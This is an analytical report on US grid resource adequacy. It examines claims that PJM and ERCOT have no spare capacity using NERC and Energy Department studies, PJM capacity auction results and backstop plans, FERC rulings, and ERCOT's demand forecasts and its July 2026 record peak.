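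The federal government has tried to force such delays. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order a plant to run during a war or when "an emergency exists", such as a sudden increase in demand or a shortage of generating facilities. In 2025 the department used it to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open shortly before its planned closure. The owner, Consumers Energy, had spent years arranging replacements. Michigan's utility regulator and MISO had approved the plan after finding that the new sources would more than replace the plant.

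Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and a group of environmental organizations challenged the order and won on 11 September 2026. *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026) reports that the court vacated the order. *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running* (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026) reports that the decision was unanimous.

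The department argued that an emergency need not be imminent, according to a headline in Utility Dive's *Trendline on Reliability*. This makes some sense, because a demolished plant can't return when a shortage arrives three years later. But the D.C. Circuit's opinion in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026) limits the emergency power to a risk of substantial harm that calls for immediate action by the department itself. The judges reasoned from the order of the statute that planning for shortages several years away belongs to the states. Section 202(a) helps states and utilities plan together, 202(b) lets them ask federal regulators for help, and 202(c), the emergency power, comes last.

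The ruling cancels only one order for one plant, but its reasoning would threaten any other order that relies mainly on long-range forecasts. The government can seek further review. Opponents are challenging at least one later order. In Public Citizen's *Motion to Intervene and Request for Rehearing and Stay*, an expert witness calculates that MISO's northern and central area had 5 to 7.5 GW of unused capacity, after setting aside operating reserves, during the tightest hours of the January 2026 storm. That weakens the claim of an emergency, though any plants running under federal orders would have added to the surplus.

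The case leaves other ways to delay a closure. NERC wants state regulators and grid operators to be able to keep a plant open when reliability depends on it, and to manage the pace of closures until replacements are ready. After September, a forecaster can't safely assume that the federal government will stop announced closures, but some may still happen late.

### Why a national surplus can hide regional shortages

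Spare capacity in one region helps another only if transmission lines can carry the power. ICF says PJM and ERCOT have no spare capacity, so all 26 GW of the spare capacity it reports must be in other regions. ICF doesn't explain whether it counts a region with a shortage as zero or as a negative number. If it uses zero, the national total overstates how well supplied the country is.

NERC's summer figures show how uneven spare capacity is. The last two columns give the expected reserve margin minus the target, in percentage points.

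| Area | Target in 2030 | Above or below target, 2026 | Above or below target, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PJM | 26.3% | +11.1 | −12.4 |
| MISO | 8.5% | +2.9 | −4.2 |
| SPP | 19.0% | +13.4 | +3.6 |
| New York | 15.0% | +7.3 | +7.5 |
| SERC-Central, including Tennessee | 15.0% | +4.1 | +1.5 |
| SERC-Southeast, including Georgia | 15.0% | +20.9 | +5.9 |
| SERC-East, the Carolinas | 15.0% | +15.6 | +19.9 |
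| California | 19.3% | +32.9 | +23.4 |

California's surplus can't help PJM, because the western and eastern grids can exchange very little power. Transfers between neighboring areas are also limited. NERC puts PJM's maximum exchange with other areas at less than 2% of its generating capacity, and a bottleneck inside MISO restricts flows between its northern and southern halves. Of 863 transmission projects in development, only 38 would connect neighboring systems, down from 70 a year earlier.

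Demand is also growing much faster in some regions than in others. ICF expects total use to rise 43% in PJM by 2035 (about 4% a year) and 14.3% in New York (about 1.5% a year). Despite New York's slower growth, ICF's analysts warn that it and the Southeast could reach the same limits as PJM and ERCOT within a few years.

New York's problem is supply. NYISO's *2026 Power Trends* (2026) explains that old plants are closing or wearing out while developers add too little to replace them. *New York state is short electric resources beginning 2033* (Walton, 2026) reports that NYISO forecasts a statewide shortfall of about 225 MW from 2033, growing to 1,850 MW by 2036. But New York City and Long Island could run short much sooner, because planned closures of peaking plants there leave too little local supply. The state total doesn't show this, just as the national total doesn't show regional shortages.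 NERC rates New York an elevated risk because of the local shortage, even though the state's margin stays above its target for all ten years.

NERC's figures for the Southeast support ICF's warning more in some areas than in others. The margin in SERC-Southeast falls from 35.9% to 20.9% between 2026 and 2030, and SERC-Central ends barely above its target. The Carolinas seem to have ample capacity in summer, but NERC rates them an elevated risk from 2027 because shortages would come in cold weather. Utilities there plan to close more than 5.7 GW of coal plants over ten years and add 8.9 GW of gas. If fuel can't reach the new gas plants during a freeze, they will help less than their capacity suggests. Walton (2026), in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements*, reports that NERC warns in its latest winter outlook of pipeline and transmission limits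 in parts of the Southeast, Midwest and New England.

The *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) from FERC, the federal energy regulator, found adequate supplies in every area under normal conditions, which is consistent with ICF's small surplus today. The disagreement is about what happens by 2030.

### How NERC and the Energy Department reach such different results

NERC and the Energy Department have both tested the grid region by region. Both project shortages by the end of the decade, but of very different sizes.

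| | NERC, January 2026 | U.S. Department of Energy, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New plants counted | Those with signed agreements or under construction in mid-2025 | The same category from a year earlier, 209 GW by 2030 |
| Closures | Mainly those that owners have confirmed | All 104 GW announced, or none |
| Demand | Forecasts by utilities and grid operators | 50 GW of new data centers and 51 GW of other growth by 2030 |
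| Simulation | Probability-based, for 2027 and 2029 | Twelve weather years replayed hour by hour, for 2030 |
| Shortages in PJM, hours a year | 10 in 2029 | 430 with closures, 214 without |
| Shortages in ERCOT, hours a year | 3.6 in 2029 | 20 without closures |

NERC finds that 13 of its 23 areas in the US, Canada and a small part of Mexico face difficulties over ten years. MISO enters the highest risk category in 2028, and PJM, ERCOT, the Northwest and the Great Basin enter it in 2029. The Great Basin's rating is uncertain because NERC itself discounts the simulation results for that area.

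The Energy Department's best-known result is that hours of shortage rise from 8 a year to 818 by 2030. They rise to 270 even if no power plants close. According to the study, unserved energy in its model represents data center growth that the grid couldn't accommodate, since operators would refuse to connect customers they couldn't serve. The shortage hours are therefore not forecasts of blackouts.

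The study estimates that only 23 GW of perfect capacity would bring every region back to the department's standard in 2030. Its results table labels this as the case without closures, but the text describes the calculation as including them. Either way, the department finds a shortage about as large as the surplus ICF finds. The main reason is that the department counts 209 GW of new plants and ICF counts 445 GW. At ICF's average of 43%, the extra 236 GW would provide about 100 GW at peak.

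The department's main case is lopsided because it assumes that owners carry out every closure they have announced and that developers finish only the projects that were well advanced in 2024. Owners can change their plans when capacity becomes scarce, and some already have. The study is more useful for judging how much closures matter. In it, avoiding them halves the hours of shortage in PJM.

In *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*, Brooks, Goggin and Wilson (2026) argue that NERC's newer assessment has a milder version of the same problem, and that NERC is too pessimistic about power plants, imports and data centers. They work at Grid Strategies, and four environmental groups commissioned their review.

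Brooks and colleagues' point about plants is their most persuasive. NERC counts a data center once its owner has made enough commitments for planners to study it, but leaves out a power plant until its studies are finished and it has a signed agreement. By 2030, some plants that were still under study will be running. When Brooks and colleagues add the projects they consider likely to connect, most of the summer shortages disappear.

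Brooks and colleagues probably overestimate how much capacity will connect by 2030, because they remove only the share of projects that developers usually withdraw and treat the rest as likely to connect. That remainder includes projects that may still be waiting. In PJM, 14% of requests made from 2000 through 2019 had led to working plants by 2024, developers had withdrawn 77%, and most of the rest were still waiting after five years or more.

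Brooks and colleagues also object that NERC's reserve margins include only imports under firm contracts. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, MISO imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW of it on to SPP. But a region can't rely on such help in every storm, because severe cold can cover several regions at once. The Energy Department still finds shortages in a model that lets regions share power each hour.

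The last adjustment cuts data center growth by two thirds. Half of the cut comes from the chip-based estimate of 65 GW discussed earlier, and half from assuming that many data centers will run on their own power at peak times. Every region meets its summer target for 2030 only with this cut. NERC already makes a similar assumption for Texas, where a 2025 law lets ERCOT order new large customers to reduce their use in an emergency. Applying that assumption to the whole country depends on rules and contracts that most regions don't yet have.

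NERC describes the projections in its assessment as a snapshot, not a prediction, and says that lower demand forecasts would shrink the shortages. The assessment also leaves out most of the plants in new fast-track programs. MISO's program alone could add over 20 GW of summer capacity by 2030, enough to eliminate the shortfall NERC finds there. According to a more recent Utility Dive headline, MISO's outlook has improved because planned additions are growing faster than demand. ReliabilityFirst, which monitors reliability in much of the PJM area, still warns in *Resource Adequacy Report assesses looming grid reliability risk amid surging load growth* (2026) that both PJM and MISO could miss their targets by the end of the decade.

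NERC's figures are best read as the outcome if developers sign no further agreements, and those of Brooks and colleagues as the outcome if most things go well. Delays matter in both. When Brooks and colleagues remove wind and solar from the projects likely to connect, shortages return across large parts of the Midwest, Southeast and West.

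## Testing the claim that PJM has no spare capacity

ICF has not shown how it concluded that PJM has no spare capacity, but anyone can check the claim against PJM's capacity auctions. Each auction covers one future year, from June through May. Afterward, PJM publishes how much accredited capacity it secured and how much it needed. In each of the two most recent auctions, PJM secured over 6 GW less than it needed.

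### How the auction works

Through an auction, PJM pays the owners of power plants and batteries to be available during a given year, on top of what they earn from selling electricity. It also pays customers who offer demand response. PJM normally holds the auction about three years ahead, but it is catching up after delays, so the July 2026 auction came only 23 months before the year it covered.

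1. PJM forecasts the peak and calculates the reliability requirement.
2. It sets a demand curve, which gives the most it will pay for each quantity of capacity. The further the quantity falls below the requirement, the higher the price.
3. Sellers offer accredited capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first until they meet the curve.
4. Every accepted seller receives the same price, in dollars per megawatt of accredited capacity per day (MW-day).

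A price cap matters when capacity is scarce. Suppose the invented grid needs 11.5 GW and receives offers for 11 GW below $325 per MW-day and another 0.2 GW at $400. With a cap of $325, it buys 11 GW, pays $325 for all of it and is 0.5 GW short. PJM agreed to a similar cap, and a price floor, with the governors of its 13 states. In April 2026 FERC extended both to the auctions for 2028/29 and 2029/30, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026).

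Utilities pass the cost on to their customers. Liu (2026), in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*, explains that PJM bills each supplier for its customers' share of demand in the five highest summer hours. A data center drawing a steady 100 MW would pay about $12.3 million a year at the newest price cap.

The auction is a better check on ICF than another consultant's model because its supply figures come from owners who commit to deliver the capacity. Its demand figures are still a forecast, and they account for most of the doubt about the shortfall.

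### From the forecast peak to the shortfall

For the year starting in June 2028, PJM forecast a peak of 165,954 MW. It wanted installed capacity, which is close to nameplate capacity, equal to 120% of that peak. PJM counts on about 78.3% of its plants' installed capacity on average, so in accredited terms it needed 94.01% of the peak. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) sets out the method:

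*165,954 MW × 0.9401 = 156,013 MW*

The requirement is below the peak because PJM's plant ratings mostly reflect winter risk, and the plants can produce much more than those ratings on a summer afternoon. PJM measures supply on the same basis, so comparing supply with the requirement is fair.

The table compares the two latest auctions, using PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) and *2027/2028 Base Residual Auction Reserve Target Shortfall Report* (2026).

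| | Auction of December 2025, for 2027/28 | Auction of July 2026, for 2028/29 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast peak (MW) | 164,580 | 165,954 |
| Requirement as a share of the peak | 92.6% | 94.01% |
| Requirement (MW) | 152,400 | 156,013 |
| Bought in the auction (MW) | 134,478 | 138,318 |
| Supplied by utilities that arrange their own (MW) | 11,299 | 10,864 |
| Total secured (MW) | 145,777 | 149,182 |
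| Shortfall (MW) | 6,517 | 6,831 |
| Reserve margin, against a target of 20% | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| Price per MW-day, at the cap both times | $333.44 | $325.00 |

Subtracting the December total from the requirement gives 6,623 MW, the figure in early accounts. PJM now gives 6,517 MW because it deducts from the requirement about 106 MW of use that some customers had promised to cut when prices rise.

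The requirement rose by 3,613 MW between the two auctions, but demand growth explains only about 1,270 MW. The other 2,340 MW comes from higher plant ratings. When PJM credits each plant with more capacity, a 20% margin of installed capacity equals more accredited capacity. The higher ratings also raised the supply that PJM counted, so much of the increase in both supply and the requirement was an accounting effect. New plants and upgrades added 525 MW, compared with 774 MW in the December auction, while the forecast peak grew by about 1,375 MW.

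PJM could have overlooked usable capacity that was never offered in the auction or was offered above the price cap. In July, sellers offered 1,277 MW that PJM did not buy. Another 6,203 MW of installed capacity was not offered, and nearly all of it was exempt from having to take part. At the average rating, those 6,203 MW would count as about 4,860 MW. Adding both amounts would still leave PJM about 0.7 GW short. PJM would have a surplus only if it also reclaimed the capacity that plants sell to other regions.

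### When the surplus ran out

The auction report also gives reserve margins for earlier years. These can help determine whether PJM has already run out of spare capacity, according to ICF's release, or will run out after 2027, as Utility Dive reported.

| Year starting in June | Target margin | Margin secured | Price per MW-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14.9% | 19.9% | $50.00 |
| 2023 | 14.9% | 20.3% | $34.13 |
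| 2024 | 17.7% | 20.4% | $28.92 |
| 2025 | 17.8% | 18.5% | $269.92 |
| 2026 | 18.6% | 18.9% | $329.17 |
| 2027 | 20.0% | 14.9% | $333.44 |
| 2028 | 20.0% | 14.7% | $325.00 |

PJM met its target through May 2027, but exceeded it by only 0.3 percentage points in the final year. On a peak of around 155 GW, that is roughly 0.5 GW of installed capacity, less than one large data center campus might use. The shortfall begins in June 2027, so the release's wording is closer to PJM's figures. A company planning to connect in 2027 can't count on unused capacity.

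Part of the shortfall comes from a stricter target. The 14.7% margin for 2028/29 would almost have met the target for 2023/24. PJM has since changed how it rates plants, and more of the risk in its simulations now falls in winter, so the old target would probably be too low today. Still, the margin is about 5 points lower than in 2022/23, regardless of the target.

Spare capacity elsewhere in PJM may not help the places where data centers cluster. PJM's planning parameters for 2029/30 show that the Dominion area in Virginia and the Commonwealth Edison area around Chicago could not import enough power in some emergencies. The limit on imports into the Chicago area has fallen by 68% since the previous auction, partly because of data center growth.

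### Why PJM still expected enough power in summer 2026

The summer of 2026 falls in the last year in which PJM met its target. NERC's summer assessment put PJM's margin even higher, at 11.1 points above target, probably because NERC counts what plants can supply on a summer day.

Even a year with a shortfall is unlikely to bring long blackouts. When PJM (2026) announced the July results, it said that missing the requirement means "slimmer reserves and a greater level of risk", but not necessarily that it will fail to serve its customers. The 6,831 MW gap is 4.4% of the requirement. On the invented grid, a gap of about that size raised expected shortages from one to four every ten years. Planners would consider that a serious failure, but most years would still have no shortage.

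In its outlook for the coming winter, PJM (2026) expects to have 182,426 MW of operational capacity for a record winter peak of about 147,500 MW and 3,200 MW of exports. That leaves nearly 32 GW in reserve, so PJM could lose about 17% of its capacity at the peak hour and still meet demand. But PJM also stresses that generators must perform well in the cold, and its ratings allow for losses above 17% in some kinds of plant.

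Reserves can also become tight in a year that meets the target. On 1 September 2026, PJM applied for and received a federal emergency order, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Under the order, PJM had to run specified plants as needed and could call on customers' backup generators as a last resort around the highest alert level, when an operator is about to cut off customers or has already begun.

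### The backstop and the curtailment plan

PJM's rules already provided for a special auction after three consecutive shortfalls of more than one percentage point, and July's was the second. PJM's board acted sooner, announcing in January a one-time purchase of new capacity, now known as the backstop procurement. The governors of PJM's states and a White House energy council backed the same approach that month.

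PJM's board settled the design in July. *CIFP Reliability Backstop Procurement* (PJM, 2026) set out how PJM would subtract from its purchases any new supply that utilities or data centers arrange themselves, and any large loads that agree to cut their use, to avoid paying twice to cover the same demand. PJM filed the plan with FERC on 31 July. *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall* (Howland, 2026) reported PJM's estimate that data center demand could grow by 70 GW by 2038, and its warning that the plan would work only if states protected ordinary customers from the costs.

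PJM's other proposal, "connect and manage", dealt with data centers that connect before new supply is ready. According to *PJM Reforms In Progress* (2026), a data center that neither contracted for new capacity nor took part in the backstop would have to cut its electricity use when demand was high. PJM could then connect data centers without buying capacity to serve them in the hours when supply is tightest.

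FERC ruled on the backstop on 29 September, the day before PJM planned to start taking offers. It accepted the proposal but suspended it for five months to examine three issues. Troutman Energy Report lists these as how to divide the costs, what utilities owe if they leave PJM, and how much collateral they must post. FERC also encouraged PJM to file a revised version instead of waiting for that review. PJM postponed the purchase, and FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Energy Department sided with FERC on 8 October and urged PJM to make large new users pay for the generation and equipment they need.

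About ten days after the backstop ruling, FERC rejected most of the curtailment plan. It found that the plan intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) notes that two small pieces survived. This decision may matter more than the delay to the backstop, because curtailment was the only one of the two plans that could have relieved the grid without waiting for new power plants.

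On 29 October PJM filed an amended backstop. PJM (2026) now aims to open bidding on 1 March 2027, close it on 28 March, set the final quantity on 28 April and publish results on 10 May. It would sign contracts of up to 15 years and pay an average of no more than $555 per MW-day. That is 71% above the July auction price, which sellers can count on for only one year. Buying the full 6,831 MW at that limit would cost about $1.4 billion a year.

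The amended plan divides this cost according to how much large-load demand grows in each area between the actual 2026 summer peak and the 2028/29 forecast. Each local utility must report its own firm growth. The plan also drops an earlier provision that let some municipal utilities and cooperatives opt out.

In November PJM also proposed studying new large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). That could help PJM match data centers with supply, but it would make little difference for 2028.

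### What the lower forecasts do to the shortfall

Before the backstop begins, PJM will recalculate how much capacity to buy. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies estimate that the amount could fall from 6,831 MW to as little as 630 MW because utilities have lowered their forecasts of large loads, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*.

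If lower forecasts account for the whole drop of 6,201 MW, the utilities have taken about 6,600 MW off the peak:

*6,201 MW ÷ 0.9401 = 6,596 MW*

That is 4% of the forecast peak, but it removes 91% of the shortfall. The estimate is the low end of what Jefferies considers possible, so the final figure could be higher.

Something similar happened with the previous auction, which used a forecast of almost 165 GW for summer 2027. PJM cut that forecast soon afterward. Energy Connects' *Key US Power Grid Cuts Demand Outlook on Overstated AI Boom* puts the cut, in rounded figures, at about 4 GW, from 164 GW to 160 GW. A cut of that size lowers the requirement by about 3.7 GW, which eliminated more than half of the 6,517 MW shortfall without a new plant.

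The utilities may have cut their latest forecasts because of the backstop, even if just as many data centers are coming. Under the backstop, a utility that reports more growth will owe more money, and its other customers may have to pay if the data centers never open. Ascend Analytics' *Key Implications of PJM's Newly Released Proposal for its Backstop Procurement Process* predicted that forecasts would become more conservative "once these financial commitments carry real costs". Utilities had much less reason to exclude doubtful projects before the backstop, so the old forecasts were probably too high, and the new ones could be too low.

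R Street's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts* concludes that PJM should check utilities' figures more closely. PJM has begun to do so. In September, 12 utilities presented their requests for the 2027 forecast, and PJM is reviewing those requests under new guidelines on how likely projects are to go ahead.

ICF's claim still holds under the Jefferies estimate, but barely. A grid that is 630 MW short has no spare capacity for a data center missing from the forecast. But the estimate is a reason not to treat a shortage of many gigawatts as certain. The size of the shortage depends mostly on which proposed data centers PJM expects to be built, and it can change by 6 GW in a few months.

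### The next auction

PJM plans to take bids from 9 to 15 December 2026 for the year starting in June 2029, and to publish the results on 22 December. It forecasts a peak of 171,916 MW, almost 6 GW higher than for the year before, and a requirement of 158,712 MW. The price can't exceed $337.83 per MW-day.

A rough calculation suggests that this auction could end further below the requirement than the last two. PJM's average rating falls from about 78.3% to 76.7%, so the plants that supplied 149,182 MW for 2028/29 might count for only about 146,000 MW. Without any new plants, PJM would be about 12.7 GW short of the requirement. This probably overstates the gap, because some new plants will enter the auction and part of the fall in the average may come from new solar farms with low ratings. The table also shows the effect of taking the same 6,600 MW off the 2029 peak.

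| Year starting in June | Shortfall using the auction's forecast (GW) | Shortfall after the forecast cuts (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6.5 | about 2.8 |
| 2028 | 6.8 | as little as 0.6 |
| 2029, if the same plants return and no others join | about 12.7 | about 6.6 |

So the cuts would delay the worst of the shortage by about a year, unless utilities lower their forecasts for 2029 by even more.

The December auction still uses the forecast PJM published in January, which includes new data centers. PJM had planned to leave them out, but withdrew that plan after FERC rejected the curtailment rules. So on 27 November the consumer advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois asked FERC to postpone the auction, remove large data centers from the forecast and make PJM buy capacity for them separately. PJM's independent market monitor estimates that counting the data centers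 will add $5 billion to $10 billion to the cost.

That estimate is plausible. If PJM bought the same quantity as in July, it would pay about $17.1 billion at the new cap and $9.2 billion at the floor. Data centers would therefore add $7.9 billion if they alone raised the price from the floor to the cap. The monitor already attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from the previous four auctions to data centers, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026).

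PJM replies that every forecast is uncertain and that the advocates haven't shown this one to be unreliable enough to justify a delay. It also argues that a change this late would disrupt the market. Liu reports that FERC had not ruled by 4 December, and FERC's deadline for responses is two days after bidding ends. The advocates have the better argument about the forecast, because utilities have lowered their own figures since January. But removing every data center from the forecast would make it too low, because many are already under construction and will need power.

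### Synapse's worst case

The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission wanted its own estimate of how bad the shortages could get, so after a November 2024 conference on the subject, it hired the consulting firm Synapse Energy Economics. Synapse worked with Mondre Energy and Aspen Technologies to model how several combinations of supply and demand would affect prices and reliability on PJM's grid over the next decade. It published the study on 14 September 2026.

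The worst case DiGangi reported, shortages on more than 13 days a year, falls within the wide range of other estimates. If each of those days had five to ten hours of shortage, the total would be 65 to 130 hours. NERC estimates 10 hours for 2029, and the Energy Department estimates 430 hours for 2030 if all announced closures go ahead.

Pennsylvania's regulators can use the worst case to judge how much is at stake, but it is a poor guide to what will probably happen. PJM's present shortfall is about 4% of its requirement, and shortages on 13 days a year would require a much larger gap. For the gap to grow that much, PJM would have to keep connecting data centers for years without enough supply or the authority to curtail them. FERC's October decision has made it more likely that PJM will lack that authority than when the study came out, but the utilities' lower forecasts make such high demand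 less likely.

### Why so few new plants are coming

The July auction brought in only 525 MW of new capacity, although prices hit the cap and had already been high for three auctions. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy told Utility Dive that "the current system doesn't work to bring online new capacity" and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (*PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Howland, 2026). Critics mainly blame PJM's slow interconnection process, its price cap or its treatment of renewables and batteries.

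PJM blames equipment shortages, local permitting and the speed of data center growth more than its own process. A large data center can open within 12 to 18 months, much faster than a gas plant. PJM says about 57 GW of projects have finished its studies and have signed or received agreements, yet many are still not under construction. It cites research from Columbia University's Sabin Center that found at least 30% of large wind and solar projects fail while seeking approval for their sites.

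However, PJM's own account also shows how slow the old process was. A plant due to open by June 2027 had probably applied between 2015 and 2021, so its developer was responding to prices and demand from years earlier. PJM's new reviews are faster, but they don't undo the delays to earlier applicants.

Low prices also had a lasting effect on supply. Since 2020 developers have canceled about 24 GW of projects that had signed agreements, including 13.5 GW of gas. At the 75% rating for combined-cycle plants, that gas would have supplied about 10 GW, more than the whole shortfall. Auction prices were between $29 and $140 per MW-day for most of the years the developers would have been planning for, so many of the plants probably looked unprofitable. PJM was also using up an old surplus. Owners closed about 54 GW of capacity between 2011 and 2023, which seemed safe while demand was flat.

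**The price cap** explains little of the shortage so far. Even if PJM had bought everything on offer in July at any price, it would have been about 5.6 GW short. Because of the wait for turbines, no price in 2026 could get a gas plant built by 2028. The cap could matter much more after 2030, because it limits what investors expect to earn from plants they order now. PJM accepts that a cap can reduce investment, and it is willing to pay up to $555 for 15 years in the backstop, which suggests that one year at $325 isn't enough to finance a new plant.

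Greene and Willey (2026), in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem*, blame the market's dependence on short-term prices, not competition itself. Their explanation fits the evidence better than the argument about the cap alone. Prices rose more than ninefold between 2024/25 and 2025/26, and a lender deciding whether to finance a plant that will run for 30 years can't rely on either price. Long-term contracts would solve that problem, but someone would have to bear the risk that the data centers don't come.

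PJM's new fast track accepts up to ten projects a year, each of at least 250 MW, and aims to connect them within 36 months. *PJM Reforms In Progress* objects that these terms essentially shut out batteries and renewables. Excluding solar does little harm to reliability because PJM gives it a low rating. The objection is stronger for batteries, since PJM rates four-hour batteries almost as highly as simple gas turbines and developers can build the batteries much sooner.

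PJM's second transition group, which is still moving through its studies, totals 29.8 GW, including 11.6 GW of solar, 6.4 GW of storage and 5.5 GW of gas. At PJM's ratings for 2029/30, and assuming four-hour batteries and combined-cycle gas, the whole group would supply roughly 11 to 13 GW, depending on how PJM rates the projects that combine technologies. Storage would supply 3.7 GW, almost as much as gas. If developers finish half of the group, that half would supply around 6 GW, a little less than the July shortfall.

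An earlier study, Synapse Energy Economics' *The Next Decade in PJM*, found that adding more "advanced energy technologies" would improve reliability in 2030 and 2035 and save $178 billion over eleven years. The savings depend on developers being able to build those projects, which local opposition and PJM's interconnection rules have often prevented. Opening the fast track to smaller batteries is one of the few changes that could add capacity before 2030.

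## Testing the claim that ERCOT has no spare capacity

ERCOT has no capacity auction, so the check used for PJM doesn't work in Texas. Nobody there commits to supply a set amount of capacity for a future year, and there is no official shortfall to look up. Whether Texas has spare capacity depends on the reliability standard and demand forecast used.

### How Texas pays for power plants

ERCOT runs an *energy-only* market. Power plant owners earn money by selling electricity and by standing ready to balance the grid at short notice, but unlike owners in PJM, they receive no separate payment for capacity. According to an ERCOT study (2025), Texas has no mandatory reserve margin, and ERCOT has generally run with lower operating reserves than other grid operators.

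Developers therefore depend on the few hours when power is scarce and prices jump. Ascend Analytics' *Can ERCOT's Energy Supply Keep Pace with Soaring Demand Appetite?*, published in July 2026, estimates that a plant could have earned more than $180 per kilowatt from prices above $500 per megawatt-hour in 2023, but less than $10 in 2025. Earnings fell because the weather was mild and developers had added so much solar, wind and storage. PJM's latest capacity price of $325 per MW-day is about $119 per kilowatt a year. Few lenders will finance a Texas plant that could earn more from scarcity than PJM pays for capacity in one year and less than a tenth of that two years later.

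Texas also has very few power lines to other grids, so it can't import much in a shortage.

### The reliability standard

The Public Utility Commission of Texas adopted a reliability standard in 2024. Like the common US rule, it allows one shortage event in ten years on average, but it also limits shortages to less than 12 hours and to a size that lets utilities rotate the outages among their customers.

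The extra limits matter because the common one-in-ten rule counts every shortage as one event, whether it is an hour of outages on a hot evening or a disaster like that of February 2021, when millions of Texans lost power, many of them for days. A grid could meet that rule and still be at risk of a long winter blackout. In *Reliability Standard 2025-2026 Magnitude* (2025), ERCOT asked transmission companies for the information it needed to set the limit on size.

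ERCOT has to test the grid against this standard every three years, but it doesn't buy capacity to meet it. ERCOT (2026) gave a provisional summer reserve margin target of 22% for comparison with other regions. That figure could change when ERCOT finishes its delayed reliability assessment.

### Demand forecasts from 120 GW to 368 GW

ERCOT's newest long-term forecast is too high to use for planning. In April 2026, ERCOT projected that peak demand would reach 278 GW in 2029 and 368 GW in 2032 (ERCOT, 2026). The record at the time was 85.5 GW. New state rules shaped the method, which counts the large loads that utilities report. ERCOT's chief executive, Pablo Vegas, called the result "higher than expected future load growth" in a statement quoted by Texas Scorecard.

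Most of the requests behind such figures are at a very early stage. In the spring, ERCOT (2026) counted 445.8 GW of large loads in its queue. No studies had been submitted for about 321 GW of that, or 72%, and only 5.9 GW was connected and drawing power.

ERCOT offered the commission two ways to adjust the forecast. One would apply the share of earlier projects that opened on time. The other would count the projects furthest along in ERCOT's new process for studying large loads in groups. ERCOT (2026) reported that the commission chose the second in June. The new figure was not due until mid-August, and a state audit of data centers then delayed the process.

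These changes also disrupted ERCOT's main report on supply and demand, the *Capacity, Demand and Reserves* report. ERCOT skipped the May 2026 edition, so the newest is from December 2025, with the next due in December 2026. The December 2025 edition uses an adjusted version of the previous year's forecast. The table gives that edition's summer figures, which Texas RE (2026), the organization that monitors reliability on the Texas grid, presented in February.

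| Summer | Forecast peak, hour ending 5 p.m. (GW) | Demand in the hour ending 9 p.m. (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
| 2027 | 103.7 | 91.1 |
| 2028 | 120.9 | 108.3 |
| 2029 | 127.9 | 115.5 |
| 2030 | 138.0 | 126.2 |

In this forecast, the reserve margin is 18.3% at the peak hour of summer 2026. According to the Sierra Club's *Texas Transmission Series Part 1* (2026), margins then shrink every year and turn negative in 2028, in both summer and winter. The Sierra Club adds that the 2025 law on large loads will probably keep many of the requested projects from connecting.

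ERCOT had already cut this forecast for 2030 from 208 GW to 138 GW. The higher figure was the total that utilities reported, based on signed contracts and on letters in which an officer vouched for a project. To reach even 138 GW, peak demand would have to grow by almost 12 GW a year from its 2026 level. It grew by less than 2 GW a year between the record peaks of 2023 and 2026.

Signed contracts cover less than half of the forecast growth in peak demand from 2026 to 2028. In Texas RE's figures, contracted large loads rise by 10.4 GW over that period, from 4.9 GW to 15.3 GW, while the forecast peak rises by 26.7 GW.

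### Summer 2026, worked through

The year 2026 is the best one to work through because the summer is over and the forecasts can be compared with the real peak. A margin of 18.3% above a peak of 94.2 GW implies that ERCOT counted on about 111.4 GW of capacity:

*94.2 GW × 1.183 = 111.4 GW*

This is approximate, because ERCOT may have subtracted some demand that customers had agreed to cut. The table keeps the 111.4 GW fixed and changes the peak. The last column subtracts the requirement, which is 122% of each peak under the provisional 22% target.

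| Peak demand used | Peak (GW) | Reserve margin | Spare capacity (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the medium and large loads reported to ERCOT | 112 | −1% | −25 |
| The most ERCOT expected in its detailed summer outlook | 98 | 14% | −8 |
| The adjusted forecast of December 2025 | 94.2 | 18% | −3.5 |
| The actual record | 91.1 | 22% | 0.2 |

Texas Scorecard took the 112 GW and 98 GW figures from ERCOT. The same power plants are 25 GW short of the target in the first row and almost exactly meet it in the last.

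The last row makes the grid's spare capacity look slightly larger than it is, because planners must prepare for hotter weather than they end up getting. Even a few months ahead, counting the full list of requests overstated the 2026 peak by about 21 GW.

To have a 22% margin in 2030, Texas would need about 57 GW more capacity than ERCOT counted on in 2026 if demand reaches the 138 GW peak. It would need 142 GW more for the utilities' 208 GW, and 35 GW more for Ascend's forecast of 120 GW. These figures are for accredited capacity, not nameplate capacity.

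### The record of 22 July 2026

Demand reached a record 91,134 MW in the hour ending at 6 p.m. on 22 July, during a heat wave, according to ERCOT's *Monthly Operational Overview July 2026* (2026). The previous record was set in August 2023. ERCOT forecast that demand would pass the July record on five days in late August, but in September Utility Dive still gave July's peak as the record. The highest weekly average, 74.5 GW, came in the week ending 22 August, according to Mey (2026), writing for EIA.

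Gas supplied 48% of the electricity at the peak and solar 32%, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). That is about 44 GW of gas and 29 GW of solar.

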